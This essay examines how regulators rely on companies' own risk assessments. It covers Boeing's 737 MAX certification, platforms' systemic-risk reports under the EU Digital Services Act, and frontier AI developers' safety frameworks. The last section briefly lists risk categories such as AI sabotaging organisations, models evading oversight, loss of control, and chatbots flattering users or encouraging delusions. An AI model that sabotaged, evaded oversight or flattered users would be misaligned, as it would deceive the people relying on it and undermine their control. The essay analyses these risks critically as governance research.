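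In a contract signed in December 2011, Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines that it would reduce the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191 aircraft, so Boeing stood to lose at least $200 million, and possibly $391 million or more, from this customer alone.

The MAX's chief project engineer, Michael Teal, told House committee staff that Level B training was a "design objective". In 2013 managers rejected a backup speed indicator because it would add cost and might lead the FAA to require simulator training. That June, staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because emphasising that it was new might have "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan. In July 2014, two years before the FAA made even a provisional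 decision, Boeing announced that pilots who flew the 737 NG wouldn't need a simulator course.

Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, handled much of the company's contact with the FAA about training. When colleagues discussed possible simulator training in March 2017, he wrote that "Boeing will not allow that to happen." Later that year, after persuading an airline not to use simulators, he told a colleague that he had saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$". These messages are strong evidence of a financial motive, but they don't show that Forkner or his colleagues thought the aircraft was unsafe.

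Through its description of MCAS, Boeing had some influence over whether the FAA saw a new system that needed close attention or a small addition to an old one. The German banks, by contrast, could not redefine default. An AI developer may have a choice similar to Boeing's when it decides whether to present a model as new or as an update.

### Which FAA officials knew about the change

One FAA group judged whether the MAX met airworthiness standards, and another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, set the minimum training for pilots. In June 2015 Boeing told the training group that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn. After the redesign, Boeing told some airworthiness staff that MCAS could now activate at low speed but did not tell the training group, according to the facts it admitted in its agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice.

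Hours after senior managers approved the redesign in March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. House committee staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

In August 2016 the training group provisionally chose Level B. On 15 November, Forkner noticed in a simulator that MCAS was active at low speed. He wrote to a colleague, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", and the colleague replied that it wasn't a lie because nobody had told them. Shortly afterwards, an official from the training group asked Forkner about the simulator session. According to the agreement, Forkner deliberately withheld the change from the official. A week after the session, he proposed deleting MCAS from the group's draft report because it was "outside normal operating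 envelope", and he repeated the request in January. The group's report, published in July 2017, didn't mention MCAS, and neither did the manuals and training materials for American airlines.

It is less clear how much the airworthiness staff understood. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that Boeing had not told the FAA about the scope and potential safety effects of its changes to MCAS, according to *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (*American Machinist*, 2020). This appears to conflict with the Justice Department's account, but the two may be compatible, because Boeing could have told some officials that MCAS worked at lower speeds without giving them a new analysis of what would happen if it failed.

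### How the criminal case ended

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing met certain conditions. Boeing accepted responsibility and agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion. Of this, $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines, including money Boeing had already paid them, and $500 million was for the victims' families. The fine was $243.6 million, the amount Boeing estimated it had saved because the FAA did not require simulator training. A fine equal to the gain is a weak deterrent if the firm might escape detection. A firm with a 50% chance of being caught could expect to gain about $122 million from the same savings, before counting compensation or the effects of a crash.

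Prosecutors charged Forkner separately with fraud, but in March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him of the four counts of wire fraud it considered. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers didn't tell him about the changes to MCAS and that he was a scapegoat.

The Justice Department later determined that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate compliance programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor did not approve the deal (Fortune, 2025). In May 2025 the two sides reached a non-prosecution agreement under which Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures, and could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor.

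O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he said he had no authority to reject the government's decision, even though the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". The Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court, ruled against the victims' families on 31 March 2026. *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reports that the court refused to reconsider in May. The prosecutions of Boeing and Forkner therefore ended without a conviction.

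### Concealment, fragmentation or lost expertise

In its 2021 account, the Justice Department blamed two technical pilots, Forkner and a colleague. It said that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers did not facilitate it. The messages, and Forkner's silence when an FAA official asked about the simulator session, support the claim that someone withheld important information. But Boeing had a good reason to accept a settlement that cleared its senior managers. Forkner did not sign it, and a jury acquitted him of fraud. The acquittal makes it harder to say that Forkner intended to deceive anyone, but the FAA's training group still worked from outdated information.

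Deception by two pilots also can't explain the engineering decisions, because the pilots did not choose to rely on one sensor or decide against repeating the failure analysis. A second explanation is that people at Boeing and the FAA held different pieces of information and nobody put them together.

| Information | Who had it at Boeing | What the FAA learned before the first crash |
|---|---|---|
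| A test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond (2012) | Engineers, test pilots and at least four authorised representatives | No evidence that anyone told it |
| MCAS could activate at low speed (2016) | Engineers and senior managers, and later the technical pilots | Some airworthiness staff knew, but the training group did not |
| Faulty sensor readings and repeated activation might be dangerous (2016) | Engineers, test pilots and an authorised representative | The representative did not pass on the concern |
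| A warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft (2017) | Staff, including an authorised representative | Boeing did not disclose it |

Teal said that when he approved the redesign he didn't know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had responded so slowly. If he was telling the truth, even the chief project engineer had too little information to judge the danger.

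The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that included NASA and several countries' aviation authorities, reached a similar conclusion in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Shepardson and Freed (2019), in *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*, quote the panel's finding that Boeing's certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as "a complete and integrated function". The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the process still led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS.

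Boeing also seems to have withheld information that did not threaten a large sum of money. In August 2017 it discovered a fault in the warning about disagreeing sensors. It planned to correct the fault with a software update in 2020, but kept delivering aircraft and didn't tell airlines. The FAA did not consider the warning necessary for safety, and fixing it would not obviously have endangered the simulator exemption. Poor habits of disclosure, as well as the Southwest contract, may therefore help explain why Boeing withheld information.

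But the fragmentation was partly deliberate. Boeing staff presented MCAS as part of an existing system to avoid extra scrutiny and training, so a commercial motive helped determine what the FAA examined.

The third explanation is that the FAA had delegated so much that it could no longer ask the right questions. The international panel found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the MAX and that those specialists had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS, according to Engineering News' *Regulators’ 737 Max approval faulted by international experts*. In a later staff survey, 54% of employees in the FAA's certification service said it did not delegate appropriately. FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts in some disputes with Boeing, including one about the MAX's rudder cables, so better expertise alone would not have helped in those cases.

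The training group did ask about the simulator session, so the main problem there was the answer it received. The FAA could also produce its own risk estimate. In December 2018, after the first crash, it calculated that without a fix to MCAS there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, with more than 2,900 deaths. Although it no longer depended on Boeing for an estimate of the danger, the FAA judged that it could wait for Boeing's new software and let the MAX keep flying. The second crash came three months later.

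Fragmented analysis best explains the design, since it accounts for decisions that the technical pilots never made. Withheld information better explains why the FAA approved the training and left MCAS out of its report. The FAA's limited understanding made both failures more likely, but it does not excuse Boeing for withholding information.

### How much delegation remains

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a crew command, and how that system might fail. For significant changes to an existing model, manufacturers must assess the effects of failures on the whole aircraft, use realistic pilot response times, and update the assessment when the design changes again. The FAA must also check the assumptions about human behaviour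 behind a critical new design feature before it delegates findings about that feature.

The law keeps delegation, but it gives the FAA a say in who may act as an authorised representative, provides those employees with FAA advisers, and prohibits managers from interfering with their work. This should make it easier for representatives to raise concerns with the FAA, although they still work for the manufacturer.

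AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the FAA accepted all 14 recommendations the inspector general made in 2021. But he warned that "much work remains", according to Gates's *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight* (2021). Testing by the regulator can also have problems. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

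In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authority to carry out delegated work for another three years, so Boeing employees still act for the agency. The FAA has been more cautious about final checks on individual aircraft. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing the certificates that each new MAX needs before it can fly, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In September 2025 it gave some of this work back, with Boeing and the FAA issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. This lets the FAA compare its inspectors' findings with those of Boeing's employees, but the comparison can only reveal faults in how an aircraft was built, not hazards that Boeing overlooked in the design.

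## Online platforms' reports on their own systemic risks in the European Union

The FAA left Boeing to identify the risks of its own design. The European Union also relies on large online platforms to assess themselves, but its Digital Services Act (DSA) lists the broad kinds of harm they must look for and requires them to examine how their design contributes. The act is therefore a test of whether a list written by lawmakers can stop companies from leaving out risks that threaten their business. For a platform funded by advertising, the obvious risk of this kind is that the features that keep users watching may harm them, because most remedies would make users watch less.

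### What the act asks of a platform

The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires them to identify and assess their systemic risks every year. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that the act doesn't define this term but gives a non-exhaustive list. According to *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025), the list covers illegal content; fundamental rights; elections and public security; and a last group that includes public health, gender-based violence and users' well-being. For all of these, the platform must examine its content moderation, terms of use, advertising, handling of data and algorithms, including the recommender system, which chooses what each user sees next. The act's preamble also mentions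 design that may cause addictive behaviour, so a platform can't easily argue that compulsive use is out of scope.

Article 35 requires the platform to reduce the risks it finds through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. Under Article 37 it must pay for an independent audit every year, and Article 40 lets approved researchers request its data. Article 42 requires it to publish the assessment and the audit, without confidential material. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises compliance and can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

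Lawmakers chose the categories of risk, but each platform decides which specific dangers belong in them, how to measure those dangers and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Commission can overrule it later. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) examined eight platforms' reports and noted that no regulator had told them what method to use. Only Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, shared an approach, so nobody can compare reports across companies the way researchers compared German banks' default estimates.

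### The first published reports

According to the DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports*, 19 of the 25 services then under these duties published their assessments for the first time between 22 November and 4 December 2024. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a network of campaign groups, read the reports on Google Search, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. Its *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) concluded that the reports focused on harmful content posted by users and overlooked risks from the platforms' own design, such as compulsive use.

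| Service | What its report said about compulsive use | Main measures it listed |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | The service may stimulate behavioural addiction in children | Break and bedtime reminders, and no automatic playing of the next video for supervised accounts |
| Facebook | One mention of "problematic use" in 95 pages, as background to a measure | Time management tools |
| Instagram | No specific risk named | Time management tools |
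| TikTok | No acknowledgement that its design might contribute | Screen-time tools |
| X | Heavy use may increase the risk of depression, anxiety and self-harm | A ban on promoting suicide or self-harm |

X's ban on certain posts doesn't address heavy use, the risk it is meant to reduce. Meta said it had assessed mental health across all its risk areas. The campaign groups replied that, as a result, overuse had almost disappeared from Meta's reports.

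The reports sometimes admitted indirectly that design matters. Meta wrote that it limits how much shares and comments affect the spread of sensitive topics. That makes sense as a safety measure only if their normal influence can do harm, but Meta described the remedy without assessing the harm. X cited a 2021 study in which Twitter's own researchers found that the company's algorithm amplified political content, and right-leaning content more than left-leaning. X's report used the study to show how hard it is to establish that recommender systems cause political bias.

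This analysis has weaknesses. The groups behind it want platforms to change their designs, and they support their central claim with examples rather than a count of how much of each report deals with design. They also read the public versions, so a risk that seems to be missing might appear in the confidential text that the Commission receives. They noticed that most of the data in the reports was already public. Platforms have published statistics on removed posts for years, so the reports may emphasize content partly because that data was already available.

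YouTube is also a counterexample, because it sells advertising too and still named addiction as a risk. But the Knight Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, notes that YouTube didn't state in its report whether its time management tools reduce that risk. The campaign groups also cite a test in which researchers posed as a 13-year-old in Ireland watching a video about eating disorders for the first time. One in three of the videos YouTube then suggested contained harmful content about eating disorders, and nearly three in four were about eating disorders or weight loss.

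### Did later reports improve?

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a campaign organisation in The Hague, reviewed the reports of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube from 2023 to 2025, focusing on fundamental rights. Its *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026) found that the reports had become easier to read but their content had not meaningfully improved. The platforms gave some information about the algorithms that remove posts but none about those that recommend content or target advertisements. No platform meaningfully assessed its effects on privacy, although all five collect vast amounts of personal data. YouTube discussed other companies' access to its users' data but not how its own profiling and targeting affect those users.

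Liberties and EPD, two European groups that work on civil liberties and democracy, compared the reports published in 2024 and 2025 for seven services, focusing on elections and public debate. According to Arning's summary for Liberties, they found no relevant progress.

TikTok did make one important change in its 2025 report by addressing "rabbit holes", in which a recommender shows someone more and more of the same kind of video. The campaign groups had criticised its first report for saying almost nothing about them. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, found the risk in the 2025 report under the name "Concentrated Content". TikTok accepted there that recommendations based on past behaviour may narrow what people see, that repetition may harm them even when each video is within the rules, and that recommender systems may contribute to extended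 use.

TikTok's report didn't separately measure the risk of repeatedly showing users similar videos. It put repetition in one category with extended use, dangerous challenges and social comparison, and rated the whole category "Medium" after accounting for safeguards, so a reader can't tell how serious each danger is. Part of the evidence for the rating was the removal of videos that broke the rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But TikTok's main safeguard against repetition works on videos that don't break the rules, so removals don't show whether it works. TikTok could delete every forbidden video within a minute and still show a depressed teenager 50 permitted videos about sadness in a row. TikTok also didn't state in the report how much repetition it tolerates.

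Other platforms' evidence has similar gaps. X reported that users appealed about 2% of one type of post label and that 1% of those appeals succeeded. It took this to mean that the labels were about 99% accurate, but nobody rechecked the 98% that users didn't appeal. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) found no formal connection between the risks in Instagram's assessment and the moderation figures that the company publishes separately.

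These gaps can carry over into the EU's own view of the risks. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, must publish an overview of the most prominent risks. According to Creatives Unite's *First DSA Report Points to Key Systemic Risks on Large Online Platforms*, the first overview drew on the platforms' assessments and audits, independent research, and contributions from civil society. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the Board's work, argues that the Board needs to examine the platforms' assessments critically and use outside analyses.

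### What the Commission found for itself

The Commission opened a case against TikTok in February 2024 and one against Meta in May 2024. It could read both companies' full reports and demand internal documents, so it could judge what was missing much better than the campaign groups could.

| Preliminary finding | What the company's own assessment lacked, according to the Commission | Changes the Commission wants |
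|---|---|---|
| TikTok's addictive design, 6 February 2026 | Signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it | An end to infinite scroll over time, effective screen-time breaks, a different recommender |
| Addictive design of Instagram and Facebook, 10 July 2026 | Features such as personalised recommendations, autoplay and infinite scroll, minors' use at night, and how optimising reels and stories could lead to excessive use | Autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, effective breaks, a recommender less focused on engagement |
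| Rabbit holes in TikTok's "For You" feed, 6 November 2026 | An adequate analysis of how the recommender leads people into harmful repetition | Recommendations based on stated preferences instead of viewing time, and more accessible controls |

The Commission also argued in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) that TikTok's screen-time tools were easy to dismiss and that its parental controls took time and skill to set up. It made much the same criticism of Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), and added that Meta had disregarded available information about minors' use at night.

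TikTok rejects the findings. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the February finding a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of the platform and promised to challenge it by every available means. TikTok called the November finding "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). None of the three findings is final. The companies can inspect the evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult the Board before deciding on a fine. The Commission also issued preliminary findings in April on under-13s using Meta's services and in July on TikTok's protection of minors. It is still investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram.

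Some lawyers doubt the legal basis of the Commission's Meta finding. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls that basis contestable and argues that the decision is better understood as strategic and symbolic. The courts may eventually have to decide how far a duty to assess and reduce risks lets a regulator dictate a product's design.

The rabbit-hole case is the most informative about how much regulators depend on companies, because the Commission built part of the risk model itself. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Commission's investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They concluded that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed were ineffective, that refreshing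 it helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. An official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". The Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms can't adapt to them, as the Federal Reserve long did with its models.

An outsider can therefore study some risks of a product without the company's code. But the Commission also used TikTok's internal documents and data. It spent two and a half years building its capacity to investigate, and users were exposed to the feed throughout.

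### Interest, ignorance or habit?

If the Commission's findings stand up, redaction doesn't explain the gap the campaign groups found, because the Commission had the confidential material and still concluded that important signs of compulsive use were missing. According to Martin, officials accepted that TikTok had identified some of the issues in its own assessments but said it had failed to analyse them properly. This refines the groups' conclusion, since by 2025 the problem, at least at TikTok, was closer to understatement than to omission.

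Comparing platforms reveals little about their motives. Most of the services that the campaign groups studied depend on advertising, and YouTube, which has as much reason as the others to avoid the subject of addiction, was the one that named it. Comparing what each company reports with what it omits is more informative. Platforms count the posts they remove in great detail, and they could count repeated recommendations or late-night sessions from the same records of user activity, so a lack of data doesn't explain well why they measure only removals. YouTube similarly covered the privacy risks from third parties but not those from its own advertising.

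Ignorance is also a weak explanation for the gaps in the platforms' reports. Amnesty International published research on TikTok's rabbit holes in 2023, and Dittmer (2026) writes in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that the Commission's findings closely echo it. ECNL found that the platforms' reports did not address Amnesty's research, although under the act's preamble, platforms should use the best available information.

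Some evidence also comes from inside TikTok. The campaign groups cite documents from an American lawsuit that allegedly show that TikTok's screen-time tool had little effect on how long teenagers spent on the app, yet TikTok listed the tool among its safeguards. According to an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg and described by Martin, the company kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A company can compare such a group with its other users to measure whether the changes work, and the result would have been much better evidence for a risk report than the number of deleted videos.

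The omissions and weak measurements mostly concern features that bring in money, and a Commission official told journalists that the TikTok investigation was "addressing a business model". None of this proves that anyone at TikTok or Meta decided to hide a risk from the Commission. Staff who write compliance reports may never see the results of product experiments, much as Boeing's chief engineer said he never heard about the slow test pilot.

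The Commission has started to turn its findings into rules that don't depend on a company's own assessment. In September 2026 it proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying only on engagement to choose content for children. Officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired this part of the proposal.

### Auditors whom the platforms pay

The platform chooses and pays its auditor, usually a large accounting firm such as KPMG, EY or Deloitte. The act forbids fees that depend on the result, but an auditor that wants the contract again next year still has a reason not to upset its client. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) discusses this danger as "audit capture" and mentions rotating the firms or having the state fund independent auditors as alternatives. It doesn't show that payment changed any particular audit opinion.

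The auditors' methods may be a bigger problem than their fees. Solarova and colleagues studied how auditors checked compliance with the rules on explaining recommendations, advertising to minors and using sensitive data in advertisements in the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. The auditors followed a general assurance standard whose techniques come from financial auditing. They inspected documents, interviewed managers, watched procedures and repeated some of them. These techniques can establish that a control exists and worked on the day of the check, but they suit accounting records better than a recommender that behaves differently for every user.

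An auditor could confirm that TikTok tells people why it showed them a video without discovering that the explanation is false. In research that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. The researchers found this by creating accounts and checking the explanations they received. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to run similar tests, with simulated users whose age and interests the auditor controls. They also found that auditors applied different methods to identical rules, partly because the Digital Services Act leaves important terms undefined. Their study doesn't cover audits of the risk assessments, but those audits face at least as much uncertainty. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) reports that methodological frameworks for assessing systemic risks are still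 missing.

The auditors' record on compulsive use and children is mixed. According to the campaign groups, neither YouTube's risk report nor its audit report mentions how anyone evaluated YouTube's measures against addiction, so the audit left open whether those measures work. X's auditor faulted the company and made recommendations on protecting minors, but X dismissed them on the grounds that minors are "a very small proportion" of its account holders. A platform may reject an auditor's recommendation if it explains why, and only the Commission can force it to fix a problem that an audit finds.

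Independent researchers could provide another check, using the data they are entitled to under Article 40. ECNL doubts that this will make up for weak reports. Few civil society groups have the expertise to analyse the data, and platforms often make access difficult or refuse it.

### ChatGPT comes under the same duties

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It will have to assess ChatGPT's effects on users' mental and physical well-being, elections, fundamental rights and minors. These duties are separate from those in the EU's AI Act, which apply to the models behind such products.

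Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has about 159 million users in the EU. OpenAI has built search into the rest of the product, so it may be hard to say where the regulated service ends. A narrow reading would let OpenAI leave out harms that arise in long conversations without any search, such as those from a chatbot that flatters its users, while a broad reading would cover the whole design of the product. *Between Search and Platform* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's position under the act, notes that systemic risks often arise from how a service is designed and how it makes money.

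The public will have to wait to see which reading OpenAI chooses, because the act lets a company publish its assessment after the audit. Google dated its first assessment August 2023 and published it about 15 months later. On the same timetable, OpenAI's first would appear in spring 2028, when the version of ChatGPT it describes will probably be long out of date. The Commission can ask for the assessment much sooner.

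## What frontier AI developers' safety frameworks cover and leave out

Frontier AI developers chose which harms their safety frameworks cover, whereas lawmakers chose the harms that online platforms in the EU must examine. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish these frameworks, and twelve have done so. The EU now has a required list of harms for AI models too, but the frameworks came first and still shape what the companies test. They concentrate on a few catastrophes, such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, and contain little about harms from the ordinary use of a successful product. Developers may have chosen these dangers because they are the most serious or because they are the easiest to admit.

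### From a named danger to a release decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, covers four dangers: help with making known chemical and biological weapons, help with designing new ones, AI systems that sabotage the organisations relying on them, and AI that automates research. Each has a threshold, which for known weapons is met if a model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

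Anthropic's staff test whether a model can do this. If it can, the company promises protections at least as strong as a package it calls ASL-3. The package includes classifiers (programs that block dangerous questions and answers), limits on who may bypass them, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and measures against theft of the model. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that estimates the danger remaining after such safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic must get an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public report also leaves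 out important information.

The developer therefore chooses the dangers, sets the method, holds the data, judges the result and decides what its thresholds mean. For example, a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI. Suppose that models normally improve each year by as much as a ninefold increase in computing power would achieve. Doubling the speed would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold increase. In July Anthropic clarified that only an actual acceleration counts. If progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, and the tools kept it at ninefold, AI would be responsible for half of the progress (since 3 × 3 = 9), but the model would not have crossed the threshold. Anthropic argues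 that progress might then continue at the same pace rather than accelerate uncontrollably. That argument is reasonable, but a regulator might have wanted to consider it before Anthropic made the decision.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI counts a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 outside analysis, notes that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. This gap may help explain why OpenAI paused training in 2026 while it worked out new requirements for GPT-6 Astra.

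Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has covered harmful manipulation since September 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepMind was the only one of the twelve companies to cover all four of manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. The table compares seven developers' frameworks, using the 2025 versions for all except Anthropic's.

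| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds | Threshold | Threshold | All four |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | Threshold | Threshold | All four |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Microsoft and Amazon |
| Loss of control | Threshold | Research topic without a threshold | Levels for models that could evade oversight | xAI, and Microsoft in part |
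| Manipulation | No | Removed in April 2025 | Threshold | None |
| Emotional dependence | No | No | No | None |
| Job loss | No | No | No | None |
| Concentration of power | Only as a result of automated research | No | No | None |
| Internal use | Risk Reports include the riskiest internal models | In part | In part | Meta would stop developing a model if safeguards failed |

A company may still study a risk marked "no" in this table. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, mentions research on job losses, cyberattacks, suicide and self-harm, the encouragement of users' delusions, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Anthropic says it prefers to study a few dangers thoroughly, and that it chooses them by their likely damage, how much AI adds to the danger, whether history makes the scenario believable, and how hard it would be to get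 early warning. But its research on other risks has no threshold that would commit the company to holding back a product.

### Scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored the frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Meta got 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18%, and xAI 16%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%, so the low scores partly reflect companies' choices and not just how new the field is.

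Nine of the twelve companies monitored two to four kinds of risk, and most didn't explain why they had left others out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored above 10% for explaining their exclusions. OpenAI and Meta published criteria for including a risk but didn't show which criteria the excluded risks had failed to meet. Cohere, a Canadian developer, said it left out AI systems that act or copy themselves autonomously because research on them was still immature. None of the twelve committed to a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified.

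The researchers scored only the published frameworks, so a company with good internal practices and a vague document would score badly. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The scores are still some evidence against a purely commercial explanation. The three lowest belong to Cohere, Naver and Magic, which don't build the most capable models and so have less to lose by describing those models' dangers in detail. Inexperience or a lack of outside pressure explains their weak frameworks better than a wish to hide something.

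xAI's record is more suspicious. In February 2025 it promised to have outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it had dropped the promise and replaced "would" with "may" in several others. Stelling and colleagues also report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version omitted. Grok 4, the model that xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft thresholds for cyberattacks. xAI may have concluded that the thresholds were badly designed, but it published no explanation, and removing them after a model has crossed them is what one would expect from a company protecting its product.

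### Two lists from outside the industry

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks over a five-year horizon. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the experts who reported their employer, only 4% worked for a frontier AI company. The experts estimated the chance that each risk would lead to a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, first if nobody adds safeguards and then if governments and companies adopt practical, cost-effective ones.

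| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | With practical safeguards | Coverage in the seven frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | Main subject |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | Main subject |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | Anthropic, in part |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | No threshold |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% | No threshold |
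| Inequality and unemployment | Over 10% | 11% | None |
| Environmental harm | Over 10% | 12% | None |

The experts and the developers both considered weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities possible causes of a catastrophe, but the experts also included social and economic harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also covers more than the developers do. It discusses biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as well as manipulation, unreliable systems, effects on jobs, and threats to human autonomy, including dependence on AI companions.

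The Delphi percentages are weak as forecasts. Many of the participants volunteered, and they rated risks in their own fields. Such specialists tend to give disasters higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. Only 34 participants claimed expertise in environmental harm. The panel also counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is roughly a thousandth of the world's annual output, so a moderate rise in unemployment could qualify. Anthropic reserves the word for dangers such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Unemployment can therefore be a catastrophic risk for the Delphi panel and fall outside Anthropic's policy because their definitions differ.

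The study also gives developers some grounds for leaving emotional dependence out of a document about catastrophes. The experts ranked "overreliance and unsafe use", the category that includes it, twentieth out of 24 for severity, although it came eighth when they chose the risks that most concerned them. Developers can't use the same argument to leave out the concentration of power, which ranked fourth for severity.

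### What developers study and disclose

A developer could carefully study a risk that its framework leaves out. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from leading AI companies and American universities. It found that corporate research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while attention to problems after release, such as bias, declined. It also found large gaps in research on misinformation, persuasive and addictive features, and the use of AI in medicine and finance.

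Companies have unusually good evidence in these areas, since they can see how people use their products. But published papers are an imperfect guide to what a company knows, because it may study addictive features and keep the results private. A regulator with access to the files could correct such a failure of disclosure.

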